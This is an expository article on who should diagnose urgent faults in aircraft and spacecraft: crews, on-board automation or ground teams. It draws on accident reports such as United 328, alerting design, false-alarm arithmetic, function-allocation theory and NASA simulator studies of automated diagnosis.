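# Whether crews, on-board automation or ground teams should diagnose urgent faults in aircraft and other safety-critical vehicles

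## What it takes to diagnose a fault in a moving vehicle

Fault diagnosis means finding out which component of a machine has failed, and how. A mechanic in a workshop can switch the machine off and swap parts until the fault is gone. An aircraft, a spacecraft or a driverless car usually has to keep moving during diagnosis, and whoever makes the diagnosis may have only seconds. That can be the crew, if there is one, or on-board automation, meaning computers in the vehicle that work without a link to the ground. It can also be done by remote monitoring, in which people or computers outside the vehicle watch its data and advise or command it.

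A fault is a defect or malfunction in a component, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis is working out which component is causing it. *Model-based Diagnostics* (Roychoudhury and Daigle, 2016) defines a failure as a condition in which a system no longer meets its functional specification. A fault can grow into a failure, as when a fan blade carries a crack for years before it breaks. The time available to diagnose a fault and respond to it runs from its first detectable sign until recovery is no longer possible.

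Diagnosis in a moving vehicle also has a different purpose from diagnosis in the workshop. Abbott (1988), in *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, calls it "operative diagnosis", which aims to keep the vehicle operating safely and leaves the question of which part to replace for later. Such a diagnosis can be coarse, and more detail is useful in flight only if it would change what somebody does. According to the experts Abbott interviewed, a pilot who knows only that the compressor has failed somehow will shut the engine down, but one who knows that the trouble is an eroded compressor blade might just reduce the throttle.

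### One engine fire, step by step

On 20 February 2021 a fan blade snapped in the right engine of United Airlines flight 328, a twin-engined Boeing 777 climbing out of Denver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* reconstructs the event in detail. The handling of the engine fire that followed can be divided into detection, diagnosis, decision, recovery action and a check on whether the action worked.

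The pilots and the on-board automation detected the fault within seconds. The pilots had just advanced the throttles when the cockpit voice recorder picked up a loud bang and the right engine shut down without any command from them. Shortly afterwards, the automation displayed an engine fire warning. A ground team would have had neither the noise the pilots heard nor the heat detectors the automation relied on, since it knows only what the aircraft transmits and what the pilots say over the radio, and in the first seconds pilots have more urgent tasks than talking.

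The automation then supplied most of the diagnosis, because the warning identified both the condition and the engine. Identifying the engine matters a great deal on a twin-engine aircraft, because a crew that shuts down the wrong one has no healthy engine left. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on designing cockpit alerts, singles out this error and recommends that there be no foreseeable way to mistake one engine's fire warning for another's. Nobody on board knew why the engine was burning. NTSB investigators later traced the fire to the violent shaking after the blade broke, which tore the main gearbox loose from the engine and ruptured a fuel heater. Given enough data, a ground team with engine specialists and the engine's history might have worked out part of this during the flight, but the crew's first action would have been the same.

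Deciding what to do involves more than choosing a checklist. *Airplane Capabilities*, a NASA Ames Research Center paper by Mumaw, Feary and Fucke, divides a crew's response to any system failure into managing immediate threats, reconfiguring the aircraft's systems and, if needed, revising the mission. The pilots of flight 328, for example, declared an emergency and turned back to Denver. At this stage, automation can display the right checklist, and a ground team can help with weather and runways and give a second opinion.

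Only the pilots could take the recovery action, the step that contains the fault or restores a safe state. They activated the fire switch, which should cut off the flow of flammable fluids to the engine, and discharged both extinguisher bottles. The automation had no authority to do this for them, where authority means the right to carry out a recovery action or to veto or override one. People on the ground could not operate the switch.

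The crew could not reliably check whether the fire was out. The fire warning stayed on after they had discharged both extinguisher bottles, correctly indicating that the fire was still burning. The warning went out shortly before landing, but the fire burned for the rest of the flight, and NTSB investigators concluded that heat had probably damaged the detectors. The crew then faced a missed fault, a real fault that the monitoring does not report. A hydraulic shutoff valve had also failed to close when the pilots used the fire switch, and leaking fluid fed the flames. About 11 minutes after the blade broke, a passenger filmed the burning engine through a window, a view that pilots do not have from their seats. Estimates of the time available depend on margins such as the certification requirement that materials in the lower part of the engine's casing withstand fire for at least 15 minutes,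 but this fire had probably burned through that part within six to nine.

### Why one fault sets off many alerts

The main alert on Flight 328 directly indicated the problem. Often, though, the crew gets a list of alerts, because a failed component disrupts everything that depends on it.

Mumaw and colleagues simulated the loss of one electrical bus, a line that distributes power to many pieces of equipment. Fourteen alert messages appeared, only one of which named the bus. The others included messages about the autothrottle, two fuel pumps, the heating of a window and several outside sensors, the windshear and ground-proximity alerting systems, and the automatic brakes. A fuel pump that has lost power may have nothing wrong with it, so a pilot who treats its message as a separate problem will be working on a symptom instead of the cause.

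In this case the source was on the list, but it may not always be. *Display Interface Concepts for Automated Fault Diagnosis* (Palmer, 1989), another NASA study, points out that aircraft carry sensors on only some of their components, so the component that started the trouble may have no message of its own. The list also changes while people are reading it, as the effects spread to more components.

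Damage can spread to systems near the failed part as well as to those that depend on it. In 2010 a rotor burst in one engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 near Singapore, and debris hit the wing and the systems inside it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes a "multitude of system failures" from this single event. The crew spent 50 minutes in a holding pattern working through the procedures for the aircraft's fault messages, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*. Some of the best information came from the cabin, where passengers pointed out damage to the second officer when he went back to look. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he reported a trail of fuel about half a metre wide behind the wing.

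### What a central alerting system does

In older cockpits, separate coloured lights and gauges showed which values had gone out of limits, and the pilots or a flight engineer worked out the fault almost entirely by themselves. A modern airliner sends these signals through a central alerting system, which ranks them, suppresses some and directs the crew to a checklist. When the FAA rewrote its alerting rule in 2010, it judged such integrated alerts more effective than separate lights at getting pilots' attention and helping them make decisions.

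Alerts are ranked by urgency. Under FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), warnings and cautions both require immediate awareness, but only warnings require an immediate response. Advisories rank below both. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and each must reach the pilots through at least two senses, typically sight and hearing. Among warnings, time-critical ones such as ground proximity normally come first. The ranking therefore gives the order in which pilots need to react, which can differ from the order of cause and effect.

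Suppressing alerts is the part of alerting closest to diagnosis. FAA guidance recommends inhibiting an alert when it could dangerously distract the crew, when the crew does not need it, or when the system can combine several consequential alerts into one higher-level alert. In the electrical example, a designer could suppress the fuel pump messages whenever the bus message is present. But the designer must have foreseen that chain of effects and written it into the logic. To that extent, the diagnosis was done years earlier, during design, and covers only the faults the designers thought of.

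The two best-known systems differ in how much of the response they display. The Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), used on Boeing, Embraer and other aircraft, shows the title of the relevant checklist alongside a master light and a sound, according to SKYbrary's *Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS)*. The Airbus equivalent, ECAM, may display the remedial steps themselves, according to SKYbrary's *Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitor (ECAM)*. Training material from KLM UK Training describes one screen that lists the corrective actions in sequence and another that shows a diagram of the affected system.

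Cockpit alerts do not give crews a full diagnosis. Mumaw and colleagues reviewed recent flight decks from Airbus, Boeing, Embraer, Bombardier and Gulfstream and found that most alerts still report component failures one at a time, each with its own checklist, even when several occur together. Few checklists cover combinations. In their electrical scenario, the crew could complete every procedure, recover only the autothrottle, and still have to work out how the remaining losses would affect the landing. Pilots in the interviews that Palmer drew on wanted to know what had failed or been affected, what was likely to fail next, and what capability remained. A list of messages gives them roughly the first of these only.

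### How a computer finds a fault

The simplest method is the limit check. If engine oil should never exceed 160 degrees, the computer raises an alert at 161. This method is inexpensive and easy to understand, but it detects faults late. Oil at 150 degrees passes the check even when it should be at 100 in the current conditions, which is a clear sign of trouble. A limit check on its own also cannot distinguish hot oil from a broken thermometer.

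A computer can detect a faulty sensor by comparing its reading with those of others that measure the same thing. If two airspeed sensors read 250 and 180 knots, the computer can detect that at least one is wrong, but not which. If a third reads 251, it can discard the 180, a procedure engineers call voting. Under FAA guidance, the loss of one sensor among several may not warrant alerting the crew, but the loss of an only sensor should. Comparison can also guard against false alarms, which are alerts or automatic actions that occur when the fault they signal is absent. Many airliners have two heat-sensing loops around each engine and give the fire warning only when both respond.

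Voting works as long as the sensors fail independently. If ice blocks two of the three airspeed probes in the same way, the two wrong readings match and outvote the right one. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or corrupts several supposedly independent channels at once, and adding more probes of the same kind does little against it. Voting is also mainly a way to find faulty sensors, so matching readings from three thermometers can indicate that the oil is hot but don't explain why.

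A computer needs some model of how the system works to trace symptoms to their source. Abbott describes one example, NASA's research program Draphys. A separate monitor compares engine readings with the values a simulation predicts for current conditions, so it can detect the 150-degree oil that the limit check misses. Draphys then looks for any single broken component that could account for all the abnormal readings.

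Suppose the first abnormal reading is N1, the speed of the fan at the front of the engine. Draphys tries each engine component in turn, following the connections in its model to see what else should be abnormal if that component were broken. Only a damaged fan or a faulty N1 sensor fits the reading. A moment later N2, the speed of the high-pressure compressor behind the fan, also becomes abnormal. A damaged fan would disturb the compressor but a faulty N1 sensor would not, so Draphys rules out the sensor without anyone having to run a test. Draphys also has a second model, of which parts are close enough to damage each other. It can use this model to connect a broken fan blade with a loss of hydraulic pressure in the wing, which no functional link would explain.

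Abbott evaluated Draphys on the symptoms of eight real airliner accidents and incidents involving engine trouble. In seven, the correct source was among the program's hypotheses. The exception was an engine that had taken in a great deal of rain. Draphys looked for a broken part, and its model could not represent a bad input. The overall result is weaker than it sounds, because four of the cases had guided the program's design and success meant only that the right answer was on the list. In two of the seven, the list consisted of the fan, compressor, combustor and turbine, which barely narrowed the fault beyond the engine itself. That may be enough for a pilot choosing whether to shut the engine down. Abbott's later summary in *Fault Diagnosis* describes the program as a workstation implementation limited to single faults in the propulsion and hydraulic systems. Simulator experiments are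 needed to measure how much such help is worth to pilots and how long they take without it.

### Who diagnoses and who acts

No matter how good the diagnosis is, someone still has to decide how much the automation may do with it. The options form a range, illustrated here with an engine fire.

| Authority of the automation | Who diagnoses | Who acts | What happens in an engine fire |
|---|---|---|---|
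| Displays data | Crew | Crew | The screen shows temperatures; the pilots conclude that the engine is on fire |
| Advises | Automation | Crew | The screen names the fire and the checklist; the pilots carry it out |
| Acts with consent | Automation | Automation, once a pilot agrees | The computer prepares the shutdown and waits for a button press |
| Acts unless vetoed | Automation | Automation, unless a pilot objects | The computer announces the shutdown, counts down and proceeds |
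| Acts without asking | Automation | Automation | The computer shuts the engine down and then informs the pilots |

Flight 328 belongs in the second row. The last row also describes systems already in use. On many airliners, the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail, shuts itself down if its detectors sense a fire while the aircraft is on the ground. This is an easy case because a shutdown triggered by a false alarm does little harm when the aircraft is parked.

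The first three rows have a human in the loop, because the action waits for a person's decision. The fourth has a human on the loop, because the system acts and a person can intervene. The fifth counts as on the loop only if the person can still stop or reverse the action in time, which depends on the time available as much as on the design. For example, a ten-second veto window is of little use to a pilot who needs thirty seconds to understand the computer's diagnosis.

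The table also shows that who diagnoses a fault and who acts on it are separate choices, which is why "should humans or computers handle faults?" is a bad question. In the same emergency, an engineer on the ground can identify a fault that only the crew can fix, or a pilot can diagnose a fault and let machinery carry out the response, as when one movement of a fire switch is supposed to close several valves. Diagnosis requires information and an understanding of the system, while acting requires working controls and the permission and time to use them.

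The drawback of separating diagnosis from consent is that the person who consents must be able to judge a diagnosis made by someone or something else. That takes time and, above all, independent information. A pilot who must approve an engine shutdown based on one set of fire detectors, with no other view of the engine, has little basis for judging the computer's diagnosis.

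## What theory says about time, information and error

Whoever handles a fault has to finish before the time available runs out:

detection + communication + diagnosis + action ≤ time available

Each term on the left is a length of time. Communication covers getting data to whoever diagnoses the fault and the diagnosis to whoever acts on it. Action includes the time it takes to work, so a fuel valve that takes three seconds to close adds three seconds.

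The table applies this condition to three deadlines. The inputs are illustrative, and real ones vary a great deal from fault to fault.

| | Detection | Communication | Diagnosis | Action | Total | Meets 5 seconds? | Meets 1 minute? | Meets 20 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 3 s | 0 s | 20 s | 7 s | 30 s | No | Yes | Yes |
| On-board automation | 0.5 s | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
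| Ground team advising the crew | 10 s | 60 s | 240 s | 20 s | 5.5 min | No | No | Yes |

On these figures, only the automation can meet the five-second deadline. Even with better diagnostic tools, the ground team would need at least a minute, because communication alone takes that long. Signal delays add to that time for distant spacecraft.

The table overstates how well both the crew and the automation perform. A crew that averages 30 seconds may sometimes need 90 and miss the one-minute deadline. The automation's half-second diagnosis applies only to faults its designers anticipated. For any other fault, it may never reach the right diagnosis, however long the deadline.

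Pilots sometimes have to decide within seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on sharing control between people and machines, describes an engine failure during the take-off roll. Below a speed called V1 the pilots should stop, and from V1 onwards they should take off. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert and decide. They can do this only because someone worked out the answer beforehand, so they need to know how fast they are going but not why the engine failed. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" when an engine failed. It worked better than a conventional warning, and pilots kept their authority without having to work out from an alert what to do.

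A quick action can also extend the deadline. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) suggests that operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. She argues that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A single fault may therefore have several deadlines. For example, automation might have five seconds to cut the fuel, after which the crew has some minutes to work out what broke and a ground team has the rest of the flight to advise on the landing.

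### How many alarms are real

A fast diagnosis is of little use if it is wrong, and when a fault is rare, most alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and a detector catches 99% of these faults but gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous flying. Over a million hours there will be about 10 faults, of which the detector catches 9.9 on average, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alarms are real, because false alarms are ten times as common as faults.

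Requiring two channels to agree, as many airliner engine fire detection systems do, can remove nearly all of these false alarms. Suppose each channel performs as just described, the channels fail independently, and two alarms agree if they occur within the same hour. The chance of two false alarms in one hour is then 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or one joint false alarm per 100 million hours.

| Arrangement | Real faults reported per million hours | False alarms per million hours | Share of alarms that are real |
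|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Two independent channels must agree | 9.8 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Two channels must agree, but 1% of false alarms have a shared cause | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

The last row shows the effect of a small common-cause failure. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from something that affects both channels, as ice has affected airspeed sensors on aircraft, joint false alarms are about a hundred times more frequent than if the channels were independent. A channel that works on a different principle, such as a vibration sensor alongside a heat detector, would help more than a third channel of the same kind. Requiring agreement also makes the system miss more real faults, nearly 2% compared with 1% for a single channel.

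Pilots can be that different channel. Suppose they feel heavy vibration 20 times as often with a real fault as with a false alarm. If they feel it after the single-channel alarm, the odds that the fault is real rise from 9.9:100 to 198:100, which is a probability of about 66%. But if their only evidence is a gauge connected to the same detector, the probability stays at 9% no matter how long they look at it.

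### When to act at once

A 9% chance of a real fault may be enough to act on, depending on what a mistake costs. Call the probability of a fault p. Acting at once is a mistake if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of needless action. Doing nothing is a mistake if the fault is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of leaving a real fault alone, over and above the cost of dealing with it. Acting is better when

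(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

On a twin-engine airliner in cruise, a needless engine shutdown means a descent and a diversion on one engine. If the harm from that, C_false, is set at 1 and the harm from leaving a real fault alone at 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the 9% alarm justifies automatic shutdown. Just after take-off the aircraft is low, slow and heavy with fuel, and needlessly losing half its thrust is far more dangerous. If that raises C_false to 10, the threshold becomes 10/30, or 33%, and the same alarm no longer justifies a shutdown. The 91% alarm from two imperfectly independent channels would justify one in both cases.

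Aircraft designers already delay some warnings around take-off. Inagaki gives the example of a fire bell that stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. The delay does little harm if the crew has minutes to respond to the fire, as on United flight 328, whereas an interruption during take-off could cause an accident immediately.

The rule's weakness is that someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is. Only the ratio between the two matters, which makes this easier, but the decision can still be sensitive to that ratio. If leaving a real fault alone in cruise were 10 times as bad as a needless shutdown, instead of 20 times, the threshold would be 9.1% and the alarm, at 9.0%, would fall just short.

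Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use similar reasoning to choose between people and automation. They compare the expected value of each, based on its rates of missed faults and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and how often the fault occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that automation misses 1% of faults and acts needlessly on 2% of the occasions when nothing is wrong, while a pilot misses 10% and acts needlessly on 0.5%. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a needless action, automation is the better choice when more than about 1 in 120 occasions involves a real fault. Below that rate, the harm from its extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of the extra faults it catches.

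Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this analysis considers accuracy but not speed. They contrast it with a model by Inagaki that assigns the task to automation when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available. The two approaches can be combined by counting a correct but late response as a miss. For example, a pilot who misses 10% of faults with ten minutes to respond might miss most of them with ten seconds.

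### When a human check is worth the delay

Between acting at once and doing nothing there is a third option, which is to have a pilot check the alarm first. Suppose the check wrongly dismisses 5% of real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. For the 9% alarm in cruise:

- Acting at once costs 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 on average.
- Doing nothing costs 0.09 × 20 = 1.80.
- Checking first costs (0.09 × 0.05 × 20) + (0.91 × 0.10 × 1) = 0.18, plus the cost of the delay.

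Delay does harm only if the fault is real, which it is 9% of the time. The check is therefore worthwhile unless the delay adds more than about 8 units of harm when the fault is real, compared with 20 units for leaving a real fault untreated. A 30-second check probably adds almost no harm when the deadline is 20 minutes away. With a five-second deadline, it would finish too late to prevent any harm, so acting at once is better.

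Just after take-off, a needless shutdown carries a loss of 10. Acting at once would then lead to an average loss of 9.1, doing nothing to 1.8, and the check to about 1.0 plus any loss from the delay. The check is still the best option if the delay is harmless, though a pilot who is busy keeping the aircraft climbing may check badly.

This assumes that the check can distinguish a real fault from a false alarm. A pilot who approves every shutdown the computer proposes adds delay but no information, so requiring that approval is worse than letting the computer act without it.

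The computer could also wait and collect more data before it raises the alarm. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, examine this trade-off in cars, where the computer detects that the vehicle in front is braking hard and the driver is not. It can warn the driver or brake by itself. The chance that a warning prevents the crash is the chance that the computer assesses both the traffic and the driver correctly, multiplied by the chance that the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking depends only on the computer's assessment. If the computer is right 98% of the time and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 78% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 98%.

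The braking system and the warning system are wrong equally often, but needless braking may get the car hit from behind, while a needless warning mainly annoys the driver and makes them trust the system less. Waiting for more data reduces false alarms in both, but it hurts the warning system more because it leaves the driver less time to react. If a person has to respond to an alert, an accurate but late one can be worse than an early, doubtful one.

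Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take over temporarily may be indispensable for safety. *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) had earlier argued against always insisting on human control, using a probability model that allowed for operators who distrust the warning system or misread the situation. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan report, drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less happy with a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might like either system less on a real road.

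### Who should do what

The arithmetic shows what to compare, but designers often do not have the error rates and response times it requires. Theories of function allocation, the division of work between people and machines, are meant to give more general guidance.

The best-known comparison of people's and machines' abilities is a list edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. According to the list, as Inagaki reproduces it, people are better at sensing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. This suggests that computers should monitor the sensors and trace the known effects of faults, while people should diagnose unusual combinations of symptoms.

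The list is only a sensible starting point. Inagaki cites critics who call it too general and lacking in numbers, and Sheridan objects that designers mostly lack the data on the particular situation that they need to use it properly. The list also treats abilities as fixed. A pilot may judge an ambiguous engine problem better than a computer when given 20 minutes, but worse when given 20 seconds or at the end of a long night. The list doesn't cover what happens to people's abilities once machines have taken over most of the work.

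*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation, often rated on a ten-step scale that runs from no computer help to a computer that decides and acts without human input.

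Inagaki illustrates the use of this separation with the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots tried to climb away from terrain with the speed brakes still extended. He argues that automation could have retracted the brakes when the pilots applied maximum thrust, because nobody would want maximum thrust with the brakes extended. This would have automated one action and left the decision to climb with the pilots.

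However, diagnosis does not fit neatly into any one of the four functions. Finding the failed component looks like analysis, but Inagaki classes choosing between rival diagnoses as decision-making. A designer following the rule "automate analysis, leave decisions to people" could therefore assign diagnosis to either automation or people.

Researchers' advice based on the model can also conflict with the time condition. A US National Research Council committee on air traffic control used the model to recommend high automation for acquiring and analysing information, but left most decisions, especially high-risk ones, to human controllers. That makes sense when controllers have time to think, but a person may be unable to make a high-risk decision within two seconds.

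No single level of automation is best for a task in every respect. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki used a computer model of an operator to simulate part of the response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. The response was fastest on average when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it in time. The modelled operator's mental load was lowest when the computer acted and then informed the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

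Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. Bainbridge explains why this matters especially for rare faults. Designers who distrust operators automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are often the hardest, and people lose the skills for them because the automation does the everyday work.

Bainbridge describes what operators lose when automation controls the process. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect when taking over. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. And someone who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. She notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, which is far longer than most urgent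 faults allow.

The false-alarm example shows how little practice a pilot might get. In a career of 20,000 flight hours, about four in five pilots would never encounter the fault, while the average pilot would have two false alarms from the single-channel detector. Pilots would therefore learn from experience that the alarm is usually wrong. Better automation makes false alarms rarer but gives pilots no more practice with real faults, which is why Bainbridge thinks the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

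Asking people to supervise the automation doesn't solve the problem, because experiments cited by Bainbridge found that even motivated people could not watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wants automation to fail obviously, and to monitor unusual changes even while it is still compensating for them. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett similarly complains that most current designs cannot detect when they have reached their limits and request help.

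Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by brief references to other people's studies, which had mixed results. In one, computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better with manual control of one simple task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In a third, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when they had an autopilot, presumably because it freed them to think. Automation may therefore help by flying the aircraft while the crew diagnoses the fault, even if automated diagnosis gives the crew one more thing to check.

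Paul Schutte, a human factors researcher at NASA, argues that allocating each task to the human or machine that performs it best will keep moving work to machines and leave pilots bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded. He would instead start from the reason for having a human on board, which he says is to handle errors and situations that nobody foresaw. He concludes that designers should give pilots the tasks that keep them ready for that role, even if a machine performs those tasks better.

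Pilots could make the major changes of course and altitude themselves while automation holds the course in between and reminds them when a change is due. When something broke, they would already know where the aircraft was and how it was behaving. If the automation was having trouble, it would alert them early that they need to take over, instead of disconnecting without notice.

This addresses the loss of practice that Bainbridge describes, and it would probably shorten a crew's diagnosis because the crew would start with a better understanding of the situation. It would not cut a 30-second diagnosis to five seconds. Pilots would also have to do more routine work, with more chances to tire or forget something, so Schutte would use automation to cover those weaknesses. The proposal depends on the claim that machines cannot match people at handling the unforeseen. That is an empirical claim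 about the machines of a particular period, and if it stopped being true, designers would have to reconsider how they divide tasks between people and machines.

Any of these schemes can create extra supervision work. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, Johnson's project for NASA, modelled four ways of dividing the work of an approach to landing, from highly automated to mostly manual. One of its measures counts the monitoring that pilots must do because they are responsible for something the automation controls. If a designer automates an engine shutdown but leaves the captain responsible for it, the captain will probably spend time monitoring the automation.

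### Raising the level of automation as time runs out

The theories so far mostly fix the division of work in advance. In *ALARMS*, Carlin, Schurr and Marecki (2012) describe a NASA-funded prototype that changes that division according to the time left. They identified 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards, including system failures, bad weather and deviations from the assigned altitude. Each possible alert has a level of urgency. A "directive" needs a response within 10 seconds, a warning within 10 to 15 seconds and a caution within 40, while an advisory is not time-critical.

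ALARMS first infers hazards from alerts using a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each hazard is to set off each alert. For example, if two different systems report an altitude deviation, the network assigns the hazard a higher probability than if only one does.

The second part is a time-dependent Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when both their results and their durations are uncertain. The state is the current urgency of each hazard. The actions are to leave a hazard alone or handle it at a given level of automation. Each action has a range of possible durations and earns a reward if it finishes before the deadline. The program finds the action with the highest expected reward for each combination of state and time remaining.

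Carlin and colleagues assume that handling by the pilot earns more but takes longer. A simplified example shows why the best choice then depends on the time left. Suppose the pilot earns 10 points and takes between 5 and 15 seconds, with all durations equally likely, while automation earns 6 points and always finishes within 3 seconds. With 15 seconds left, the pilot is sure to finish and is the better choice. With 10 seconds left, the pilot has only a 50% chance of finishing, worth 5 points on average, so automation is better. The best choice switches at 11 seconds, when the pilot has a 60% chance of finishing and both options are worth 6 points.

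The prototype behaves in much the same way. In one example with a 20-second deadline, it leaves a minor weather hazard to the pilot until about five seconds before the deadline, then switches to a higher level of automation. With two hazards, it first gives both to the pilot and later hands the less important one to the automation. It switches earlier during landing, when the model assumes pilots work less efficiently.

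The program took 40.5 seconds to solve a problem with four sensors and two hazards, twice as long as the deadline in the example. Carlin and colleagues expect an aircraft to carry solutions worked out in advance and look up the right one in flight. So even this adaptive system would rely on its designers foreseeing the combination of hazards.

The model's omissions are a bigger limitation. Its durations and rewards are assumptions, including that pilots produce better results when they have time. In the model, every action that addresses a hazard eventually succeeds, so the automation can earn a lower reward but can never shut down the wrong engine. ALARMS also converts the network's probabilities into alert levels before planning starts, so the planner cannot distinguish a 9% alarm from a 91% alarm at the same level. The model therefore covers the time condition but not the action threshold.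 A fuller model would penalize wrong actions as well as late ones.

Handing over control near a deadline is itself risky because the pilot may be halfway through a response when the computer takes over. Bainbridge stresses that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Laboratory studies reviewed by Inagaki reach different conclusions about who should start the handover. In one, people managed their other tasks more efficiently if they chose when to switch on the automation, and another found a slight disadvantage when the computer chose. But computer-started automation did better when workload could rise abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they needed it. An urgent fault at the end of a long flight combines both conditions.

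## Simulator experiments on crews and automatic diagnosis

The ALARMS planner relies on assumed figures for how long pilots take to handle a fault and how well they do it. Researchers can measure both in a simulator by giving several crews the same fault and timing each step.

Some of the most useful measurements come from spacecraft research. The Space Shuttle's caution and warning system, designed in the 1970s, did little more than check whether readings were within limits, and a single fault could set off many alarms. The crew had to pick out the message that named the original fault. Emergency checklists had the same titles as the messages, so a crew that picked the wrong message would carry out the wrong checklist.

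### Better displays, with the crew still diagnosing

*Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial of redesigned Shuttle displays at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Crews from the astronaut office dealt with malfunctions during simulated ascents and entries, first with the existing displays and several months later with the new ones. The new displays grouped information around the crews' tasks, but crews still had to work out which fault had started the trouble.

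In the hardest scenarios, several unrelated malfunctions occurred close together. The crews failed to recognise 30% of these malfunctions with the old displays and 10% with the new ones. For the slowest quarter of all malfunctions in the trial, the average diagnosis time fell from almost two minutes to 76 seconds.

Much of the difficulty therefore came from how the old screens presented the information. The crews used the new displays second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although the gap of several months should have limited this. Even with the new displays, the astronauts missed one in ten malfunctions, though they had strong reason to expect them.

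NASA never installed the new displays in the Shuttle because it lacked the time and money. Engineers had also designed software that would apply rules of thumb to the messages to identify the original fault, but it was never tried, even in a simulator. The trial therefore could not show how much automatic diagnosis would add to good displays.

### Elsie and Besi

Hayashi and colleagues addressed that question with two designs for NASA's Orion capsule, called Elsie and Besi. Both had on-screen switches and electronic checklists that highlighted the next step and skipped any that no longer applied. In an earlier NASA experiment with paper checklists, several participants never reached the last step for a helium leak, which was set apart from the other steps, even though their training had emphasised it.

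With Elsie, the operator made the diagnosis. After an alarm, operators looked at an overview screen to see which system was in trouble, and usually at a diagram of that system. They normally opened the fault log next, because only the latest five messages stayed in view elsewhere and the log could hold 54 on three pages. They learned to search first for a message about a switch that was not in its commanded position and, if there was none, for a voltage message from the component furthest upstream. They then had to find the title of that message in a menu of checklists.

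With Besi, a program called HyDE diagnosed the fault using a model of the electrical system, much as Draphys did for engines. It took five to seven seconds, then displayed one message as the root cause and set off the master alarm. An operator who agreed could select the message to open the right checklist, but still had to carry out the recovery.

The eight operators were instrument-rated pilots with 230 to 21,000 flight hours. Each trained for about 12 hours and had to pass an exam before flying seven simulated ascents with each design. Each ascent included one or two electrical malfunctions. Operators also had to watch the flight display, where a reading such as speed or thrust changed colour every 20 seconds on average. They had ten seconds to touch the reading and call out its name.

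Automatic diagnosis saved about 19 seconds on average, and opening the checklist automatically saved another 20. Linking messages to checklists takes much less software than building a diagnostic program, and Boeing had already provided a similar link on the 777. Eye tracking showed that much of the time spent on apparent diagnosis went to searching through text. Operators spent an average of 31 seconds reading messages and menus with Elsie and 11 seconds with Besi.

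Saving 39 seconds could let a crew meet a one-minute deadline, but not a five-second one, because HyDE alone would take up that time. Besi cut diagnosis time on some malfunctions from over 40 seconds to less than 25. That was still far longer than the program needed, because the operator had to judge its diagnosis before accepting it.

Operators also paid more attention to the flight when they used Besi. While working on malfunctions, they missed 30 colour changes with Elsie and three with Besi. They spent about 24% of that time looking at the flight display with Elsie and about 30% with Besi. The extra attention may matter more than the seconds saved, since a crew absorbed in a fault can fail to notice that the vehicle is off course.

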